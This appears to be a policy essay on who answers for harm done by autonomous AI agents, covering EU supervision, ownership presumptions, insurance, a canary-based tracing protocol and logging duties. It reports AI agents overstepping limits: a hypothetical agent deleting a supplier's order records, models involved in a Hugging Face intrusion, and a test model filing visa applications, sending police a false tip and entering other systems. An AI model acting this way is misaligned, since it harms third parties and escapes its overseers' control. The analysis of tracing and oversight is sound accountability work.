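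Several regulators may have to cooperate. Under the amended rules in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the EU's AI Office alone supervises an agent whose model and surrounding system come from the same company or group, with some exceptions. If a start-up builds the agent on another company's model, national authorities usually supervise the start-up, while the Commission supervises the model. National authorities also supervise most deployers, even when the AI Office supervises their agent's provider. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

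These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how well the arrangement works. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure between companies can make up for responsibility this fragmented. The Commission planned to publish guidance in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The most useful guidance would work through an example of an agent with four suppliers and specify who must stop the agent when it misbehaves.

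### What every agent still needs

Sceptics reply that an agent without an owner is mostly a fantasy, because an agent needs computing power, money and accounts, and someone supplies each of them. Even Xu, a keen supporter of independent agents, concedes that for now a person always provides an agent's legal standing, bank account or keys.

This seems right as a description of the present, and it is a good reason not to build the law around software that no one controls. But supplying an agent is different from owning it. A cloud company that rents out a server may know the customer only by an email address and a payment. The account may also be in the name of a victim, such as someone whose stolen card paid for the server.

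An agent can also outlast the person who started it. If it has $12,000 in its wallet and costs $200 a month to run, it can continue for five years without earning anything, as long as its host accepts payment from the wallet. The host could switch the agent off within minutes of a request from a court or a victim, so stopping an ownerless agent is much easier than getting compensation for what it has already done.

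Xu's proposal would make it harder even to stop such an agent. Agents would use their earnings to rent computing power from many independent machine owners, with automatic contracts handling the payments. A court might have to find and notify hundreds of owners in different countries, none of whom knew what their computer was running. The sceptics would still be right in a literal sense, because each machine would belong to someone. Lawmakers can decide what these owners must do when they receive a complaint without waiting for such networks to succeed.

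### Making suppliers check and owners pay in advance

If the sceptics are right, the law could place duties on hosts and payment companies. It could require both to check who owns an agent, as supporters of agent identifiers suggest. It could also require hosts to keep a working contact for each customer who runs many agents, and to suspend an agent when a court orders it. MiCA already requires businesses that hold customers' keys to have licences, so for those businesses the new duties would extend existing supervision.

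Such duties would not cover agents run on private computers and would give business to hosts in lenient countries. They would also burden honest customers, so, like identifiers, they make the most sense for agents that can do serious damage.

A compulsory deposit would deal with owners who disappear, because the money would be there before any harm occurred. But deposits are an expensive way to provide cover. An owner who had to deposit $50,000 would lose $2,500 a year in interest at a rate of 5 per cent. Insuring a careful shop against the whole $1 million loss, as in the earlier example, would cost about $2,000 a year plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurance would therefore cover twenty times as much for a similar price.

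A missing owner stops paying insurance premiums, so the insurer would have to tell the host when a policy lapsed, and the host would have to suspend the agent. Deposits remain useful for owners whom no insurer will accept. For either method, the required cover should depend on the owner's total activity rather than the number of agents, since one agent can place as many orders as ten.

Finally, the law could presume that every agent has an owner. It might start with whoever holds the account that pays for the agent's computing power, unless that person shows that someone else was in control. Some traffic laws similarly make a car's registered keeper pay a fine unless the keeper says who was driving. If a company has no members, the presumption could fall on its founder, so Bayern's founder would remain liable after leaving the company until another identifiable person accepted responsibility.

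The presumption should apply only to civil claims, because a payment record is too weak a basis for convicting anyone of a crime. It also has to be easy to rebut for people whose cards or computers have been hijacked. A parent whose teenager ran the agent on the family's cloud account would be a harder case. The parent could name the teenager as the real owner, but the supplier would then be suing someone with even less money than the shop.

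## Can an agent's action be traced to an account, and which records exist

Presuming that whoever pays for an agent's computing power owns the agent helps only if someone can find the paying account. The supplier has only its access log. The company running the model has a log of the input and output text and the customer to bill, but nothing in either log links it to the other.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the main obstacle to tracing agents is that the victim sees the harmful action but not the account behind it, while the vendor, which hosts and runs the model for customers, sees the account but not what the agent does in the outside world. In the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic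 that it should contact OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

Investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this but propose a shortcut, because each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

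### How the tracing protocol works

Suppose the refund agent is still emailing suppliers, and one of them complains to the police. The police have the supplier include a made-up case number, RX-58K2-QM71, in its next reply. The agent's software passes the reply to the model, so the number appears in the vendor's log. If the agent read the reply at 10:42, the police ask each participating vendor to search for the number in sessions between 10:40 and 10:44. The vendor that finds it can warn or suspend the customer, or give the police the account details if they have the legal authority to ask for them.

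The distinctive signal is called a canary. The police, a platform's abuse team or another organisation that vendors have agreed to deal with could place it, but victims would not send requests themselves. If nobody can contact the agent, the authorised party has to leave the canary somewhere it expects the agent to look, such as a web page the agent checks every day. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, which is better than finding an innocent person.

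In the original refund example, the agent has already deleted order records and may never return. The protocol might still work, because any passage the agent read can serve as the signal if it is long enough and appeared in no other session at the time. The agent presumably read some of the records before deleting them. If the supplier can find one long order number on an old invoice, vendors could search for it in sessions from around the time of the login. This is only a possibility, since the experiments used signals that the researchers had placed.

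Exact codes do not always reach the model intact. A telephone agent may mishear a reference number, and an agent handling a long correspondence may replace old messages with a summary. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are features of the content's meaning or style, such as an angry caller or a page with a particular purpose. A single feature is not enough to identify anyone, so the authorised party secretly picks a combination of several. The vendor runs a classifier, a small model trained to recognise these features, and reports the sessions that contain enough of them.

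### Detection and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested three settings: written conversations, web pages that an agent might collect, and an agent attacking practice servers. They used a language model to generate 200,000 conversations and took the web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. The attacking agent ran on a small open-weight model and tried to solve fifteen security puzzles. No commercial vendor searched its real logs.

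Searching for exact codes recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the practice servers' responses. A code of eight random letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so a chance match is very unlikely even among a million sessions. Matching web pages was harder because software often strips or condenses a page before the model reads it.

Semantic signals produced many more false matches. The table gives two thresholds for each setting, and its last column scales the measured error rate up to a million sessions.

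| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found (%) | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched (%) | Wrong matches per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 | 10.6 | 106,000 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7 | 0.23 | 2,300 |
| Practice servers | 4 of 5 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 36,000 |
| Practice servers | 7 of 7 | 96.9 | 1.8 | 18,000 |

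The figures for practice servers are rough because the error rates come from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and server sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones. This gave the classifier more text to find the signals in and may have inflated the detection rates.

Combining signals should produce far fewer false matches. Suppose the police place four signals, each of which occurs by chance in 1 session in 100. If the signals are independent, the chance that an unrelated session contains all four is (1/100)⁴, or 1 in 100 million. A search of a million sessions would then produce an average of 0.01 false matches, or one for every hundred searches.

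That result assumes that the vendor requires all four signals and that the signals occur independently. If the vendor accepts any three, the expected number rises to about 4. The vendor has good reason to accept three, because a classifier that recognises each planted signal 95 per cent of the time will find all four in only 81 per cent of marked sessions but at least three in 99 per cent. The independence assumption matters even more. If half the sessions with the first signal also have the second, half of those have the third, and half of those have the fourth, the expected number is 1,250.

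The signals in the experiments were also much more common than 1 in 100, partly because the researchers wanted planted signals to look ordinary. On the practice servers, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible signals in sessions where nobody had planted any. If each signal had a 6.3 in 28 chance of appearing, independently of the others, about 1 per cent of sessions would contain at least four of any given five. The measured rate was 3.6 per cent, which suggests that some signals tend to occur together, though the sample is too small to be sure.

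An authorised party that is still in contact with the agent can repeat the search with new signals. If errors in the two rounds were independent, two rounds at the stricter conversation threshold would find the right account 62 per cent of the time and leave about four wrong matches per million. The errors probably would not be independent, because the same customer's conversations resemble each other. A semantic search can therefore shorten a list of suspects, but a vendor should not suspend anyone based on one match, which is much weaker evidence than an exact code.

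An exact search takes time proportional to the number of sessions. Chocron and colleagues timed it on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, so a million would take about 77 times as long as their largest test, which seems manageable for a large vendor. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much bigger search, in which Anthropic searched its own records in two stages for models that had reached the open internet. But Anthropic was looking for misbehaviour by its own models and set its own timetable. A vendor answering outside requests might have to run many searches a day, each within hours, and a semantic search needs a classifier to score every session in the window.

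### Where a trace ends

The protocol covers proprietary models and open-weight models that a hosting company runs for customers. It does not cover an owner who runs a model on their own computer, because no vendor has a log to search. Semantic tracing is less reliable when the operator tries to avoid it. In a test with a well-informed operator, detection at the looser thresholds fell to 94 per cent for web pages, 71 per cent for practice servers and 19 per cent for conversations. Like agent identifiers, tracing therefore works best for people who are careless but not hiding.

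Even a correct match may not directly identify the shop. If the agent provider buys access to the model, the account with the vendor belongs to the provider, which may serve thousands of shops through it. The provider can then identify the customer behind the session only if it kept a record linking its customers to its calls to the model. Without that record, the supplier can sue the provider but still does not know who sent the agent.

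Most products will need this second step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that most rely on models in the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The firms behind these agents do not run their own models, apart from the frontier developers and some Chinese companies.

### What deployed agents disclose

Tracing would matter less if agents identified themselves, but for 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying text and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically.

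So the supplier in the refund example would probably see what looked like a person. The shop might not have much better information. Ten of the 30 agents give their users detailed records of actions along with the model's written reasoning, and six more show a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many business agents, the public documentation is unclear about whether a customer can inspect an individual run.

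Staufer and colleagues based the Index on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so a company may keep good logs without disclosing them. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index's *Further Details* describes the results as a snapshot from 31 December 2025, and some products have surely changed since then. Still, a victim deciding whom to contact has to rely on the same public documents.

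### Keeping an owner for every agent

Inside a large company, investigators may find the right account and still not know who was in charge of the agent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Almost all the specialists agreed that a company must begin with an inventory of its agents, listing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. Some companies let employees build agents from simple templates and now have thousands of them, a situation the specialists call "agent sprawl". The specialists' fears included agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to switch them off.

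An owner's name does not always show who asked an agent to act. A specialist in healthcare described an employee with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access. The agent runs with its builder's permissions, so the colleague can get the records through it. A log of credentials would point to the builder, although the colleague made the request. The specialists therefore wanted records of the user, the permissions in force and the steps leading to a decision, as well as the agent's inputs and outputs.

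In the survey, 76.1 per cent of executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2 per cent said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. These figures do not show how many of their companies have either. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and they do not explain how the survey chose its participants. The demand for an inventory of agents is still plausible, since a company cannot supervise agents it does not know about.

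An inventory goes out of date when people change jobs. A company could suspend an agent as soon as its owner leaves and restart it only when someone else accepts responsibility. The pause would do little harm if the agent drafts newsletters, but if it runs a payroll, the company would need to name a second owner in advance.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act divides the duty to keep records among three articles, all of which apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people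 who verified the result. It does not specifically require an agent that ranks job applicants to record the name of the user who gave the instruction.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for logs that deployers control. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change the period. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also tell providers and authorities about risks and incidents.

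None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Even then, they will not cover the refund agent, because it is not high-risk.

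Some industries already have stricter rules. Under Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, financial institutions that provide high-risk AI must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 has long required brokers to keep customer orders and business communications for at least three years, so an order placed by a broker's agent should leave a record. It is less clear that the text passing between a model and its tools counts as a business communication. An investigator would need that text to find out why the agent placed the order.

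### Incident reports in the United States

Two days after OpenAI admitted its models' role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill ready, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to keep forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (data a system produces as it runs). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order to shut a system down.

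The bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would apply to the largest developers but not to the shop, and probably not to the agent provider. The duty to preserve weights may be the bill's most useful feature for a court, because an investigator who has the original model can run it again.

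In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate incident reports from companies, but its statement does not define an incident, name a penalty, cite a law or tell companies which records to keep. The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), also tells companies to cooperate with law enforcement and calls the process "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

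The events behind the notice show who held which records. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not compromised any system. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The department and the police had the visa forms and the tip, while Anthropic had the records showing that a model had written them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first application.

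A duty to report therefore usefully complements tracing, because it does not depend on the victim noticing that an agent was involved. It does depend on the developer searching its own records and being willing to report what it finds. A fixed deadline, such as 72 hours after discovery, would be easier to enforce than "immediately". It would also need a rule on how often developers must search, since the 72 hours would never start for a developer that made no discoveries because it didn't search.

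### What logs cannot prove

A log may leave out the most important step. In the refund example, the vendor's record could show the model calling a tool to delete the orders and receiving the reply "done". That reply came from the agent provider's software and could be wrong. Only the supplier's server can confirm that the orders were deleted. The EU duties do not solve this, because each company has to keep only the logs it controls, and an investigator may need logs from three companies to reconstruct one action.

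The company under suspicion often holds the best evidence. In August, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) sent Anthropic a letter asking it to publish its logs of incidents in which its models had reportedly entered other companies' systems during tests. In a follow-up letter, the office asked whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed an earlier question about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity. Members of Congress can at least attract public attention when they request records, but a supplier would have to sue to get them, and would first need to know whom to sue.

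Courts can punish a party that deliberately destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before anyone complains is usually lawful. If a supplier took two months to identify an agent provider that erases its logs after 30 days, the relevant logs would already be gone.

Logs are also weak evidence of why an agent acted. According to The Next Web, in one of the incidents Anthropic found, the company's model Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was not. A defendant could cite those statements to argue that nobody, including the model, knew the target was real. The victim could reply that the model had evidence that the target was real and carried on. Neither side can be sure that the model's statements about a simulation influenced what it did next.

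A court can rely more safely on the record of what went into the model than on what the model wrote. Suppose the file containing the supplier's password was headed "supplier staff only" and the log shows that the agent opened it. This establishes that the warning reached the model. Investigators who have the original weights could then run the same task 100 times with the heading and 100 times without it. If the agent used the password in 60 runs with the heading and 90 without, the warning reduced use of the password but did not prevent it. If the numbers were 89 and 90, the warning had almost no effect. This test needs the full input, the model's settings and a simulated copy of the tools, so it will be feasible only if the company has kept much more than a list of actions.

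No log can show who was at the keyboard, so the supplier would still need ordinary evidence, such as a witness or a payment record, to connect the account to a person.

### Privacy and retention

Tracing requires vendors to keep the text that their customers' agents read, much of which is about other people. An agent that sorts a doctor's email, for example, sends patients' messages to the model, and the patients never agreed to a vendor storing them. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors run the search themselves, so that the authorised party never sees unrelated sessions. Vendors would accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them for audit. Someone would review each match before acting on it.

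These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on who counts as an authorised party. Like the safeguards for agent identifiers, they do little to protect a dissident from a government that controls the courts. False matches are a more ordinary danger. At the looser threshold for web pages, a search of a million sessions would flag about 106,000 innocent ones, and the vendor should not hand over such a list.

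It is harder to decide how long to keep logs. Anthropic could not have found the visa application from May if it had kept logs for only 30 days, but six months would have been enough. However, a thief or an overreaching government could obtain more data with every extra month of logs. One compromise is to delete most logs on a short schedule, but let an authorised party ask the vendor to preserve sessions from a narrow window while that party seeks approval to search them. This would work for a break-in, where the victim knows when it happened. For slow harms such as biased hiring, the deployer would have to keep a smaller record of each decision for longer.

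### A trial with real vendors

Experiments on synthetic conversations cannot show whether tracing works at scale. A convincing trial would use real logs from several vendors. Volunteers would run ordinary agents, some through their own account with a vendor and others through an agent provider. A referee would keep the list of who owned each agent. A separate team, without access to the list, would place signals in emails and web pages, then ask every vendor to search its logs for them after an hour, a month and five months.

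The team should mix in decoy requests for signals that nobody has placed, so that any match is a false one. With 3,000 decoys and no matches, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 would match an innocent customer. If the detection rate is near 96 per cent, about 400 genuine requests would be enough to measure it to within two percentage points. The vendors should also report the staff hours each request took and how many unrelated accounts people had to inspect.

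The most important result would be how often a request led to a person or company the victim could sue. If vendors found the right account 96 per cent of the time but only half of agent providers could identify their customer, fewer than half of the victims whose cases went through a provider would learn who had sent the agent.

The organisers could then try the method on real incidents. Suppose vendors found a match in 70 of 100 cases. With a detection rate of 96 per cent, about 73 of the 100 agents would have run on the participating vendors' models. The other 27 would have used a privately run model or a vendor outside the trial, which would give lawmakers a first estimate of how many agents the method cannot trace.
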